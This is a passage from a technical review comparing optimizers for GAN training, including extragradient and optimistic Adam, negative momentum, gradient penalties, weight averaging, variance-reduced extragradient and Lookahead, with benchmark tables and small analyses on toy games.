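Gidel and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They tested ExtraAdam, PastExtraAdam and optimistic Adam on CIFAR-10 against two baselines: SimAdam, which updates both networks simultaneously, and AltAdam5, which makes five discriminator updates before each generator update. One setup used a DCGAN, a fairly small convolutional network, trained with the original weight-clipping WGAN. The other used a ResNet, a deeper network with shortcut connections between layers, trained with WGAN-GP. An appendix adds results for the DCGAN with WGAN-GP. The main experiments used five random seeds and 500,000 generator updates.

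The table gives the best scores without weight averaging, as means over five runs with the reported spread.

| Optimizer | IS, small network, WGAN | IS, small network, WGAN-GP | IS, ResNet, WGAN-GP | FID, ResNet, WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimAdam | 6.05 ± 0.12 | 6.00 ± 0.07 | 7.51 ± 0.17 | 23.74 ± 2.79 |
| AltAdam5 | 5.45 ± 0.08 | 6.25 ± 0.05 | 7.57 ± 0.02 | 21.65 ± 0.66 |
| ExtraAdam | 6.38 ± 0.09 | 6.22 ± 0.04 | 7.90 ± 0.11 | 19.42 ± 0.15 |
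| PastExtraAdam | 5.98 ± 0.15 | 6.27 ± 0.06 | 7.84 ± 0.06 | 19.95 ± 0.38 |
| Optimistic Adam | 5.74 ± 0.10 | not reported | 7.98 ± 0.08 | 18.88 ± 0.55 |

The ResNet results are the strongest evidence for extrapolation in this group of studies. All three extrapolating optimizers beat both baselines by 0.27 to 0.47 in Inception score. They also beat both in FID, by 1.7 to 2.8 points in the case of AltAdam5. The three are too close to rank with five runs. Since optimistic Adam and PastExtraAdam need only one gradient evaluation per update, their gains over SimAdam can't be due to extra computation.

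The results differ on the original WGAN, where ExtraAdam still clearly beats SimAdam but both one-gradient methods score below SimAdam. PastExtraAdam's deficit is within the noise, while optimistic Adam's is 0.31, more than four standard errors if the reported spreads are standard deviations. This fits poorly with the view that removing rotation is what helps, because on the product game the one-gradient methods remove rotation about as well per update as extragradient does. Weight clipping may be part of the explanation, since it breaks the equivalence between the optimistic update and extrapolation from the past. But PastExtraAdam doesn't depend on that equivalence, and it didn't beat SimAdam either.

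With the small network and WGAN-GP, ExtraAdam and PastExtraAdam only tie with AltAdam5, but they compute fewer gradients. Counting each network's gradient separately, AltAdam5 computes six per generator update, ExtraAdam four and PastExtraAdam two. PastExtraAdam also beats SimAdam, which computes two as well, by 0.27. When Gidel and colleagues plotted scores against running time in this setup, ExtraAdam improved faster than either baseline.

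Their results also cast doubt on Daskalakis and colleagues' finding that ordinary Adam needs five critic updates. SimAdam beats AltAdam5 by 0.6 on the original WGAN and nearly equals it on the ResNet, both trained with a discriminator learning rate ten times the generator's. AltAdam5 has a clear lead only in the setup where the two rates were equal, as they were in the experiments of Daskalakis and colleagues. Adam with one critic update per generator update may have done worse there partly because the critic learned too slowly.

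### Sensitivity to the learning rate

Gidel and colleagues also claim that extrapolation makes the learning rate less critical, which would save tuning time even if the best score were no higher. They tested the claim with the small network and WGAN-GP, running the methods at the same set of learning rates. AltAdam5's samples changed a great deal with the rate, while those from ExtraAdam with weight averaging changed little.

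This comparison adds averaging to ExtraAdam only, so it doesn't show that extrapolation caused the robustness. Averaging alone could have this effect, since it smooths out the jumps that large steps cause in the weights. The learning rates chosen for the main experiments are more direct evidence. ExtraAdam ran at 2.5 times the learning rates of the other optimizers on the original WGAN and the ResNet, and at five times their rate on WGAN-GP with the small network. It evidently worked well at larger steps than those chosen for Adam. PastExtraAdam and optimistic Adam ran at the same rates as the baselines, so any advantage may be limited to the two-gradient method.

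### Stability late in training

Mertikopoulos and colleagues examined whether training stays good, which addresses the original worry about circling more directly than a best score does. Their first task was a mixture of 16 normal distributions arranged in a 4 × 4 grid. A generator that circles will produce points from some clusters and later move to others, which is easy to see in a plot. They trained fully connected networks using RMSProp and Adam, with and without an extragradient step, and inspected the output every 4,000 iterations up to 20,000. The generators trained without the extra step collapsed onto a few clusters or kept hopping between them, while those trained with it covered the grid much more reliably and oscillated far less. Both versions of each optimizer used the same learning rate, which the researchers picked after a grid search.

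They then trained a WGAN-GP with a DCGAN architecture on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. For CelebA they report no scores but show sample images, which they judge more faithful with the extra step. On CIFAR-10 they report IS and FID over eight seeds and 200,000 iterations. After a warm-up, Adam with the extra step scored better on both measures and varied less. Ordinary Adam peaked and then became noticeably worse.

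The two-gradient method's lead at a given iteration might only reflect that it has computed twice as many gradients. But giving Adam more iterations to match would not help once its scores have begun this late decline. Stopping early, lowering the learning rate or averaging the weights might help, but the experiment did not include these.

The study also avoids the ambiguity at β1 = 0.5. Both optimizers used β1 = 0, so the extragradient step could not have helped by canceling momentum, and both made one discriminator update per generator update. Of the three CIFAR-10 studies, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of extrapolation, but it tests only one setting, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for both optimizers.

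### Which settings the authors searched

All three groups included ordinary Adam in their CIFAR-10 experiments, but they tuned different things.

| Experiment | Ordinary Adam baseline | Settings searched | Settings fixed or copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues, DNA | not listed | learning rate, update ratio | momentum of 0.9, Adagrad's default ε |
| Daskalakis and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | at 1:1 and 5:1 | update ratio | learning rate, β1, β2, penalty and batch size, all from Gulrajani and colleagues |
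| Gidel and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | at 1:1 and 5:1 | learning rates | β1 = 0.5 and β2 = 0.9 for every optimizer |
| Mertikopoulos and colleagues, normal mixtures | yes | learning rate and other settings, by grid search | same learning rate with and without the extra step |
| Mertikopoulos and colleagues, CIFAR-10 and CelebA | at 1:1 | not stated | learning rate of 0.0001, β1 = 0, β2 = 0.9 and penalty weight of 1 for both optimizers |

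Gidel and colleagues describe their search over Adam's settings as extensive, and they fixed β1 and β2 because the values "seemed to perform well". Of the three comparisons on CIFAR-10, only theirs reports a separate best learning rate for each method. None of the three reports results for ordinary Adam at several values of β1, which makes it harder to judge whether the baselines were fair.

### Optimism with other adaptive step sizes

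Liu and colleagues trained a self-attention GAN, whose layers can relate distant parts of an image, on ImageNet. They report better samples with Optimistic Adagrad than with simultaneous Adam. This extends the evidence to a larger dataset and much larger images than CIFAR-10's. But simultaneous Adam is not the usual baseline, since they describe alternating updates as the common practice. Optimistic Adagrad also differs from Adam in its step-size rule and its lack of momentum, so the comparison can't show how much optimism contributed.

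Their CIFAR-10 experiments instead address why optimizers that scale each weight's step do better on GANs than those that don't. Their bound for Optimistic Adagrad suggests an answer, because it improves when the accumulated gradients grow slowly. Ignoring constants, the bound for reducing the gradient's size to 0.01 is about 100 million updates at the fastest growth they consider and 10,000 at the slowest. The accumulated gradients grew slowly in their GAN runs, which fits the explanation. However, this result supports adaptive scaling, which an optimizer can use without extrapolating.

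Ene and Nguyen (2020), in *Adaptive and Universal Algorithms for Variational Inequalities with Optimal Convergence*, observe that GAN researchers almost always combine one-gradient extrapolation with Adam, without a guarantee for the combination. To bring theory closer to practice, they propose AdaPEG, which uses extrapolation from the past and sets its own step size. AdaPEG sums the squared differences between successive gradients instead of the squared gradients that Adagrad sums, so its steps stay large while successive gradients are similar. On the product game with steps of 0.1, successive gradients differ by about a tenth of their size, so the sum grows about a hundred times more slowly than Adagrad's. Noisy gradients reduce this advantage, because two mini-batches give different gradients even at the same weights.

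AdaPEG matches the best possible convergence rates without needing the noise level or how fast F changes as inputs, and uses one gradient evaluation per update. The guarantee applies to the average of its trial points and assumes a condition on F that convex-concave games satisfy and GANs in general do not. It doesn't extend to optimistic Adam or ExtraAdam, which use different step-size rules.

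## The case for ordinary Adam with the right momentum and penalties

Defenders of ordinary Adam accept that two-player training can rotate, but they argue that stopping the rotation doesn't require a new optimizer. Practitioners can damp it with a momentum coefficient at or below zero, alternating updates, a discriminator that learns faster than the generator, and a gradient penalty centered on zero. The first three need no additional gradient evaluations. The penalty adds computation because training has to differentiate through a gradient, but many GANs include one anyway.

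### Zero and negative momentum

GAN papers had been using smaller and smaller momentum values for years when Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, asked whether the best value might be below zero. Gidel also led the ExtraAdam paper, so the two readings partly come from the same people. The update they study is

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − ηF(ωₜ) + β(ωₜ − ωₜ₋₁).

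A positive momentum coefficient β adds part of the previous step to the current one, while a negative β subtracts part of it, an effect that has been compared to friction. If Adam's denominators stay constant, it takes the same kind of step, with β = β1 and a step size η equal to (1 − β1) times its usual step size.

The average age of the gradients in a step shows why this helps. Adam gives a gradient from k steps ago the weight (1 − β1)β1ᵏ, so the weighted average age is a = β1/(1 − β1) steps. That is nine steps at β1 = 0.9, one at 0.5 and none at zero. At β1 = −0.5, the weights start at 1.5, −0.75 and 0.375, newest first, and the average age is −1/3, so the step approximates the gradient a third of a step ahead. Negative momentum is therefore a weaker form of extrapolation than the optimistic update, whose weights of 2 and −1 approximate the gradient a full step ahead.

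On the product game with small simultaneous steps, each Adam update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by about 1 + η²(1 + 2a), where η is now Adam's usual step size. Old gradients tilt the step outwards and predicted ones tilt it inwards, but the players spiral inwards only if they look more than half a step ahead (a < −1/2), which no β1 above −1 achieves. With alternating updates, the second player responds to the first player's new position. This supplies the missing half step and changes the factor to about 1 + 2η²a. The players then circle at β1 = 0, and they spiral outwards when β1 is positive and inwards when it is negative.

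Gidel and colleagues reached the same conclusions from the eigenvalues of the update. They proved that simultaneous updates diverge for momentum values down to −1/16, and found numerically that more negative values don't converge either. For alternating updates, they proved convergence when one player has a momentum of −0.5 and the other has none. If both players use Adam with β1 = −0.5 and a step size of 0.1, about half of the squared distance remains after 100 alternating updates. With the optimistic update, 36% remains after the same number of gradients, so negative momentum achieves much of the optimistic update's effect while storing one fewer vector.

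Their GAN experiments provide less evidence about this mechanism. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, using alternating updates and the original zero-sum loss. They varied the discriminator's momentum and step size but fixed the generator's momentum at +0.5. Negative discriminator momentum generally gave better samples and higher Inception scores. But on the product game, the average ages for the two players must sum to less than zero, and the generator's +0.5 contributes a full step, which no discriminator momentum above −1 can offset. The improvement must therefore have another cause or depend on curvature that the product game lacks. Gidel and colleagues suggest that negative momentum slows the discriminator down, which gives the generator a more useful gradient.

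### Penalties that make the equilibrium attracting

The argument for gradient penalties rests on an even smaller GAN, the Dirac-GAN, from *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018). All the real data lie at the point 0, the generator outputs a single point θ, and the discriminator is the line D(x) = ψx, so each player has one parameter. Near the equilibrium at θ = ψ = 0, the Dirac-GAN with the standard GAN loss behaves like the product game at half the step size.

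In the example, the rotation comes from the discriminator's slope, which grows while the generator is away from the data and pushes the generator towards the data. The slope is steepest when the generator arrives, so it pushes the generator past the data to the other side. Even a generator that starts exactly on the data drifts away if the slope is not zero, because nothing reduces the slope there.

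Mescheder and colleagues argue that the same thing happens with images. Real images occupy a thin surface within the space of possible pixel values, and the unregularized loss does not flatten the discriminator at right angles to that surface. Earlier work shows that if the data filled the whole space, an unregularized GAN would converge near its equilibrium at small learning rates. If the data are close to a thin surface but not confined to it, training can converge but may need impractically small learning rates.

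A zero-centered gradient penalty supplies the missing pull toward equilibrium by penalizing any slope in the discriminator. In the Dirac-GAN, a penalty of (γ/2)ψ² reduces the discriminator's slope ψ by an extra hγψ at each step, where h is the learning rate. For γ up to 1, a simultaneous update then multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by about 1 − hγ + h²/4 on average. With h = γ = 0.1, 47% of the squared distance remains after 100 updates. Without the penalty, the squared distance grows by 28%. Extragradient without the penalty leaves 78% and computes twice as many gradients. The penalty's damping is proportional to h and extrapolation's to h², so the penalty's advantage grows as the learning rate falls.

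This pull also does not move the equilibrium, because the discriminator's slope there is already zero. Mescheder and colleagues prove local convergence for more general GANs with penalties on real data alone or on generated data alone. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), the proof covers simultaneous gradient descent at small learning rates. It does not cover training that starts far from the equilibrium. In their experiments, the penalties also worked on high-resolution images from several datasets with little tuning, but this result does not show how Adam compares with an extrapolating optimizer.

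With a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update, neither WGAN nor WGAN-GP always converges, even on the Dirac-GAN. The CIFAR-10 comparisons that favor extrapolation, from Daskalakis and colleagues, the ExtraAdam paper, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues, each used one of these two losses. They therefore tested extrapolation without a reliable source of damping, and its advantage could be smaller with a zero-centered penalty.

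### Separate learning rates

Heusel and colleagues' remedy is to let the discriminator learn faster than the generator, so that it stays close to its best response to the current generator. The generator then has something close to an ordinary minimization problem. Suppose we add a curvature term to the product game, making it θφ − (c/2)φ². The discriminator's best response is φ = θ/c, so the generator's loss becomes θ²/(2c), a quadratic with its minimum at the equilibrium. With very small steps, the rotation disappears once the discriminator's learning rate is at least 4/c² times the generator's, which is 4 times at c = 1 and 400 times at c = 0.1.

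At c = 0, no ratio of learning rates is enough. Gidel and colleagues show that on games like the product game, the long-run behavior depends only on the product of the two rates, so raising one and lowering the other by the same factor changes nothing. Mescheder and colleagues likewise found that separate rates did not help on the Dirac-GAN. The Dirac-GAN violates an assumption of Heusel and colleagues' convergence theorem, which requires a best discriminator that changes continuously with the generator. It has no best discriminator unless θ = 0, since a steeper slope always does better. Separate learning rates therefore strengthen damping only when the loss already provides some, for example through a gradient penalty.

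### Adam and ExtraAdam at equal cost

*Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (Mishchenko, Kovalev and colleagues, 2020) compares Adam with ExtraAdam directly. Its main contribution is a convergence proof for the version of extragradient that reuses one mini-batch for both gradients. In a noisy game similar to the product game, this version was the only method tested that did not diverge.

Their first comparison used Fashion-MNIST and small fully connected networks that also received each image's label. They ran three seeds at each of three pairs of learning rates, and counted each ExtraAdam iteration as two so that the optimizers were compared at equal numbers of gradient computations. ExtraAdam was slower by this measure. In a second experiment, they trained a self-attention GAN on CelebA for two epochs and plotted Inception scores over five runs, but did not say which optimizer was faster.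 They concluded that extragradient may speed up training per pass through the data, but that having to compute a second gradient reduces the advantage.

Mishchenko and colleagues suspect that Adam does well partly because GANs have more structure than the general equilibrium problems for which extragradient was designed. Those problems are symmetric between the players, but several successful GAN methods treat the two networks differently. The negative-momentum experiments changed only the discriminator's momentum, and unrolled GANs, an earlier method, gives only one network extra look-ahead steps. Mishchenko and colleagues also show that extragradient has no better guarantee than gradient descent when there is a single loss to minimize, and it was slower when they trained an image classifier. If much of a GAN's training resembles minimization, the second gradient that extragradient computes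 at each step is largely wasted.

The Fashion-MNIST result is weaker evidence than the equal budget suggests. The plots show the two networks' losses, which Mishchenko and colleagues call an ambiguous measure. They also used β1 = 0.5, although they say that setting it to zero is important for the extra step to have an effect. The test therefore shows that ExtraAdam can be a poor replacement for Adam at a common setting, but not how the two compare at ExtraAdam's best setting.

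Their experiments also do not support every part of the case for Adam. They saw no significant effect of negative momentum on speed or stability when training GANs. On a mixture of four normal distributions, negative momentum rarely helped and positive momentum sometimes helped considerably, though they warn that these runs were unstable.

### Why a lower β1 allows larger steps

Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, give the most detailed support for low momentum. They approximate simultaneous Adam by differential equations and then analyze both the equations and the optimizer itself near an equilibrium. Let r be the strength of the pull towards the equilibrium and s the speed of rotation around it. Training converges locally only if the effective step size η satisfies

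η < 2(1 − β1²)r / ((1 + β1²)(r² + s²) + 2β1(s² − r²))

for every pair of r and s that occurs in the game. When rotation is much stronger than the pull, the limit is approximately

η < (2r/s²) · (1 − β1)/(1 + β1).

The average age of the gradients, a, explains this limit. In each update, the pull reduces the squared distance by a fraction of about 2ηr, while rotation increases it by a fraction of about η²s²(1 + 2a), where 1 + 2a = (1 + β1)/(1 − β1). Lowering β1 reduces the outward drift, so the pull can compensate for a larger step. Going from β1 = 0.5 to −0.5 raises the limit ninefold. The relationship is reversed in minimization, where a larger β1 allows larger steps.

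Lowering β1 below zero increases the largest stable step only up to a point. With r = 0.4 and s = 1, the largest stable step rises from 0.04 at β1 = 0.9 to 0.26 at 0.5, 0.69 at zero and 1.00 at −0.43, but is back to 0.26 by −0.9.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis leaves out mini-batch noise. The analysis also assumes that the players are so close to equilibrium that their gradients have almost vanished and ε alone sets Adam's denominator. The effective step is then the learning rate divided by √ε, or 10,000 times the learning rate at ε = 10⁻⁸. In practice, noisy gradients keep the denominator far larger. The effect should have the same direction in real training, though the numerical limits should differ.

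Feng and colleagues propose a second mechanism, which acts away from the equilibrium. With finite steps, each player's update contains a hidden term that tends to enlarge the other player's gradients. Its coefficient is (1 + β1)/(1 − β1) − (1 + β2)/(1 − β2), so a smaller β1 and a larger β2 should lead training to flatter regions, where gradients are small. Their GAN runs showed both effects, and runs with smaller gradients tended to have better Inception scores.

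However, the sizes of these effects don't fit the coefficient well. Raising β1 from 0 to 0.5 increases the coefficient by 2, and lowering β2 from 0.9 to 0.3 increases it by 17. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the change in β1 lowered the Inception score by 2.86 points, while the change in β2 lowered it by only 0.82. Most of the harm from high momentum probably has another cause, such as the outward drift.

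### The 2026 GAN runs

Feng and colleagues generally followed the WGAN-GP setup, with a learning rate of 0.0002 for both networks. They used CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another photo collection, at 64 × 64 pixels. The table gives the final Inception scores at β2 = 0.9. The reported spreads range from 0.10 to 0.46.

| β1 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, STL-10 | Plain convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Plain convolutional network, STL-10 |
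|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.16 | 4.45 | 4.94 | 6.78 |
| 0.3 | 4.70 | 4.86 | 6.32 | 7.18 |
| 0.2 | 5.22 | 5.57 | 6.52 | 7.30 |
| 0 | 7.02 | 6.45 | 6.80 | 7.59 |
| −0.2 | 7.02 | 6.97 | 7.06 | 7.38 |
| −0.3 | 7.09 | 7.18 | 7.01 | 7.79 |
| −0.5 | 7.00 | 6.88 | 6.76 | 7.52 |

Most of the improvement comes from removing positive momentum. Lowering β1 from 0.5 to zero adds between 0.8 and 2.9 points. Going below zero adds at most 0.74, and this gain is clearly larger than the spreads only for the ResNet on STL-10. In all four setups, −0.5 does worse than −0.3. These results are strong evidence against β1 = 0.5 in these setups and modest evidence for negative values over zero.

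How much β1 = 0.5 hurts also depends on other settings. The ExtraAdam paper's SimAdam baseline scored 7.51 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, WGAN-GP and the same β1 and β2, compared with 4.16 here. The learning rates differ, since the ExtraAdam paper used a discriminator rate ten times the generator's, and the networks and length of training may differ too. If the learning rates account for much of the gap, raising the discriminator's rate relative to the generator's can partly replace changing β1.

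An appendix compares optimistic Adam with ordinary Adam at several values of β1, which the earlier studies did not do. On CelebA with a self-attention GAN, optimistic Adam reached a better FID than Adam with β1 at or above zero but did not beat Adam with negative β1. Feng and colleagues found the same with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. This is the most direct evidence defenders of Adam have that changing one of its existing settings can work as well as switching to a new optimizer.

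The CelebA models trained for only 10,000 steps, fewer than good image quality normally requires, so a faster start could explain the ranking. Feng and colleagues say they did not aim for state-of-the-art results. The comparison also includes Adam at several values of β1 but the optimistic method only as a single baseline, although β1 affects that method too. And since negative momentum itself has a slight look-ahead effect, the result is stronger evidence against needing a separate optimizer than against extrapolation.

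### How much depends on curvature

This position is weakest on games of the form xᵀAy. In the same paper, Feng and colleagues prove that simultaneous Adam diverges on every such game, whatever the values of β1, β2, ε and the learning rate. The step-size limit is proportional to the pull r, which is zero here, so no positive step size is small enough. Optimistic and extragradient updates do converge on these games.

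The argument for ordinary Adam is that practical GANs are not pure product games. A zero-centered penalty adds curvature, and it doesn't have to do so for both players. In the Dirac-GAN, penalizing only the discriminator makes the generator converge too. Feng and colleagues build on a 2024 theorem by Wang and Chizat, which shows that partial curvature is generally sufficient for local convergence, as long as it has some effect on every purely rotational motion. Randomly drawn interactions between the players satisfy this condition with probability one. GANs are not random, though, and the discriminator's lack of pull at right angles to the data is the kind of structure that can violate the condition. Mescheder and colleagues find that the non-saturating loss also converges on the Dirac-GAN in the limit of very small steps, but extremely slowly.

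Alternating updates are another answer to the divergence theorem, which covers only simultaneous updates. Their effect is large even when the pull is weak. The table covers the product game with constant denominators, no noise, and a pull one hundredth as strong as the rotation for both players. Every row uses one gradient evaluation per update.

| Method | Step size | Updates needed to halve the squared distance |
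|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, β1 = 0 | 0.01, its best | about 6,900 |
| Simultaneous, β1 = −0.5 | 0.03, its best | about 2,300 |
| Alternating, β1 = 0 | 0.25 | about 140 |
| Alternating, β1 = −0.5 | 0.25 | about 15 |
| Optimistic update, simultaneous | 0.25 | about 9 |

Alternating the updates and making β1 negative closes most of the gap to the optimistic update, and this combination would converge even without curvature from a penalty or from the networks themselves. The more common setting of β1 = 0 would not, so the case for Adam as practitioners usually run it depends on that curvature.

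## The case for averaging, lookahead and variance reduction

Extragradient and optimistic methods predict the game only one step ahead, which may be too short when a full turn around the equilibrium takes thousands of steps. In the product game at η = 0.001, one turn takes about 6,300 updates, but the optimistic update needs about 690,000 updates, or 110 turns, to halve the squared distance from the equilibrium. The prediction also relies on mini-batch gradients, which may be too noisy to predict the next step well. Some researchers have therefore tried smoothing the weights over many steps, either after training (weight averaging) or during it (Lookahead). Others have tried using less noisy gradients in extragradient, which is called variance reduction.

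### Averaging with and without extrapolation

In their ExtraAdam experiments, Gidel and colleagues scored each ResNet in three ways: with the best unaveraged weights, with the uniform average of all weights since the start of training, and with an exponential moving average (EMA) with β = 0.9999, which has an effective window of about 10,000 updates.

| Optimizer | IS, no averaging | IS, uniform | IS, EMA | FID, no averaging | FID, uniform | FID, EMA |
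|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimAdam | 7.51 | 7.68 | 7.60 | 23.74 | 26.29 | 21.89 |
| AltAdam5 | 7.57 | 8.01 | 7.66 | 21.65 | 19.91 | 20.69 |
| ExtraAdam | 7.90 | 8.47 | 8.13 | 19.42 | 18.13 | 16.78 |
| PastExtraAdam | 7.84 | 8.01 | 7.99 | 19.95 | 22.45 | 17.85 |
| Optimistic Adam | 7.98 | 8.18 | 8.10 | 18.88 | 21.23 | 16.91 |

The spreads over five runs are at most 0.11 in Inception score and 1.19 in FID for every method except SimAdam, whose spreads reach 0.43 and 5.56.

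AltAdam5 without averaging reaches an Inception score of 7.57. Uniform averaging alone raises the score by 0.44 to 8.01, extrapolation alone (ExtraAdam) raises it by 0.33 to 7.90, and the two together raise it by 0.90 to 8.47. Averaging gives about half of the combined gain without any additional gradients, but it doesn't replace extrapolation. The combined gain is slightly larger than the sum of the separate gains, whereas we would expect it to be smaller if both techniques merely removed the same circling.

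The case for extrapolation is stronger on FID. AltAdam5 reaches its best FID, 19.91, with uniform averaging, but ExtraAdam and optimistic Adam both do better without averaging. The best combination is ExtraAdam with an EMA, at 16.78, and averaging closes only about a third of the gap between AltAdam5 and that score.

The type of average also matters. An EMA improves the FID of all five optimizers, while uniform averaging makes it worse for three of them. Gidel and colleagues observed that uniform averaging produced blurrier images, and suggest that FID is more sensitive to blur than the Inception score is. The blur may come from early weights, which keep their full share in a uniform average but fade from an EMA. However, an EMA can't smooth out slow rotation. With β = 0.9999, it shrinks an orbit with a period of 10,000 updates to 16% of its original radius, but one with a period of 100,000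 updates only to 85%.

Averaging helped the alternating baseline much more consistently than the simultaneous one. Across the three combinations of network and loss, uniform averaging raised AltAdam5's Inception score by 0.27, 0.26 and 0.44, and changed SimAdam's by −0.20, +0.01 and +0.17. This pattern matches the product game, where the average converges with alternating steps but not with simultaneous ones. But AltAdam5 also makes five discriminator updates per generator update, so the order of the updates may not fully explain the difference.

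In the small network trained with WGAN-GP, averaged AltAdam5 had the best Inception score of any method, 6.51, compared with 6.35 for averaged ExtraAdam. Averaged alternating gradient steps without extrapolation were also one of the two best methods in a noisy game of the form θᵀAφ with 1,000 weights per player, where Gidel and colleagues tuned each method's step size. The other was averaged extrapolation from the past.

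Averaging was much less useful in the small network with weight clipping. ExtraAdam scored 6.38 there both with and without uniform averaging, and no other optimizer exceeded 6.08 under any form of averaging. An EMA changed no score by more than 0.04. The listed settings for this network give β = 0.999, so the EMA covered only about 1,000 updates, which may have been too few.

Averaging also helps when a single network minimizes a noisy loss, because errors from different mini-batches partly cancel. These gains therefore don't show that averaging works by removing rotation.

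### How noise can defeat extragradient

*Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* argues that noisy gradients do more harm in games than in minimization. When a single network minimizes a simple loss, the exact gradient step leads towards the minimum, and a moderately noisy one usually still does. In the product game, the exact step is already perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium, so a small error can point it away from the equilibrium. The paper cites as evidence BigGAN, a large image generator whose Inception score on ImageNet rose by 46% when its developers used batches eight times as large. Larger batches had only a marginal effect in a large study of single-objective training.

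The paper also constructs a game in which extragradient converges with exact gradients but diverges with mini-batches. The game consists of n separate product games θᵢφᵢ, and each data item affects only one of them. Extragradient draws one mini-batch for the trial step and another for the update, each containing a fraction p of the items. For any one pair (θᵢ, φᵢ), there are three possibilities:

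- With probability 1 − p, the pair's item is not in the update batch, and the pair stays where it is.
- With probability p(1 − p), the item is in the update batch but not in the trial batch. The pair takes an ordinary gradient step, which multiplies its squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η².
- With probability p², the item is in both batches. The pair takes a proper extragradient step, which multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴.

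The average factor is therefore

1 + p(1 − p)η² − p²(η² − η⁴),

which is above 1 for every step size if p is at most one half. Extragradient then diverges unless each mini-batch contains more than half of the dataset. With 1% of the data in each batch, it keeps about 98% of the outward drift of ordinary gradient steps.

This failure depends on drawing two separate mini-batches. If the same mini-batch is reused, every sampled pair takes a proper extragradient step. The example is also extreme because each item affects only one pair of weights, whereas an image affects nearly all the weights in a GAN. It proves that noise can cancel the benefit of extrapolation, but only experiments can show how often this happens in GAN training.

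### Variance-reduced extragradient

The paper's remedy, stochastic variance-reduced extragradient (SVRE), uses an occasional gradient over the whole dataset to correct the mini-batch gradients:

1. Save a snapshot ωₛ of both networks' weights and compute the gradient μ over the full dataset at that point.
2. Draw a mini-batch B and compute its gradient at the current weights ω and at the snapshot. Use F_B(ω) − F_B(ωₛ) + μ as the gradient for the trial step.
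3. Draw another mini-batch, compute the same kind of corrected gradient at the trial point, and apply it from the original point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a random number of updates, on average one pass through the data, and then take a new snapshot.

The corrected gradient is right on average, and its noise shrinks as the current weights and the snapshot approach the same solution, because the two mini-batch gradients then nearly cancel. Ordinary mini-batch noise need not shrink. "Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient" proves that SVRE converges in games where the gradients pull the players towards the solution, but the proof doesn't cover GANs.

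One pass through the data with SVRE takes about five times as much computation as with ordinary gradient steps, because SVRE computes two gradients for the trial step and two for the update, and the snapshot adds the equivalent of one more. Fewer discriminator updates offset some of this on the deeper networks, where SVRE used one per generator update and ordinary training needed five to stay stable.

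The table gives the best FIDs. The shallow networks are self-attention GANs, and the deep ones are ResNets. The FIDs for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, come from a different classifier, so they are on a different scale. The last column gives results for a version of Adam adapted to variance reduction.

| Dataset and network | Alternating Adam | ExtraAdam | SVRE | SVRE with adapted Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
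| MNIST, DCGAN | not reported | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow | not reported | 37.20 | 39.20 | 38.88 |
| SVHN, shallow | not reported | 39.95 | 24.01 | 19.40 |
| ImageNet, shallow | not reported | 89.40 | 75.60 | 81.24 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 21.70 | 18.65 | 23.56 | not reported |
| SVHN, deep | 5.66 | 5.14 | 4.81 | not reported |

SVRE's clearest gains were on SVHN and ImageNet with shallow networks. On MNIST the final scores were nearly equal, but SVRE reached them with fewer mini-batch gradients. On CIFAR-10, ExtraAdam beat SVRE with both networks, and alternating Adam also beat it with the deep one. ExtraAdam was sometimes better early in training on SVHN with the shallow network, and it was faster with the deep networks.

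SVRE's main advantage with the deep networks was stability. Every ExtraAdam run eventually collapsed, while no SVRE run did, a difference the best scores don't reflect.

The CIFAR-10 results also show how much the baseline's settings matter. ExtraAdam with one update for each network reached an FID of 24.91, slightly worse than SVRE. Adding a decaying learning rate improved this to 20.70, and making five discriminator updates per generator update improved it to 18.65. These ordinary changes improved the FID by about six points, which is more than the gap between ExtraAdam and SVRE, whichever was ahead.

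The SVRE paper considers the comparison unfair to SVRE, which used constant step sizes while the baselines used Adam. But combining SVRE with Adam is difficult, because variance reduction makes the denominator of Adam's step very small. An adapted version of Adam helped SVRE on SVHN but made its FID worse on ImageNet.

SVRE may be more useful late in training. Further training with SVRE from the best ExtraAdam checkpoint on CIFAR-10 reduced the FID from 18.65 to 16.77, even though ExtraAdam diverged after that checkpoint. The experiment used a single random seed.

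### Lookahead step by step

Ordinary weight averaging leaves the optimizer computing gradients at the circling weights, so it can't stop them from diverging. One variant of SVRE addresses this by occasionally restarting training from the average. Chavdarova, Pagliardini and colleagues (2020), in *Taming GANs with Lookahead-Minmax*, turn a similar idea into a regular part of training, using an optimizer that Zhang and colleagues had designed for single networks in 2019. Lookahead repeats the following cycle:

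1. Save the current weights of both networks, called the slow weights.
2. Make k updates with Adam, ExtraAdam or another base optimizer. The resulting weights are called the fast weights.
3. Move the slow weights a fraction α of the way towards the final fast weights.
4. Restart the base optimizer from this new point.

The method moves both networks back at the same time, rather than applying Lookahead to each one separately. It stores one extra copy of the weights and computes no extra gradients.

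A line between two points on a circle passes inside the circle. In the product game with simultaneous steps and η = 0.1, 31 updates take the players about half a turn around the equilibrium. With α = 0.5, Lookahead then moves them to the midpoint between their old and new positions, which reduces their squared distance from the equilibrium to 0.8% of its starting value. The optimistic update reduces it to 73% after the same number of gradients.

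This result depends on the choice of k. At k = 63, the players complete a full turn before Lookahead moves them back, so they start and end the turn on the same side of the equilibrium, and the squared distance to it grows by 40% per cycle. At k = 5, about 47% of the squared distance remains after 100 gradients, compared with 36% for the optimistic update.

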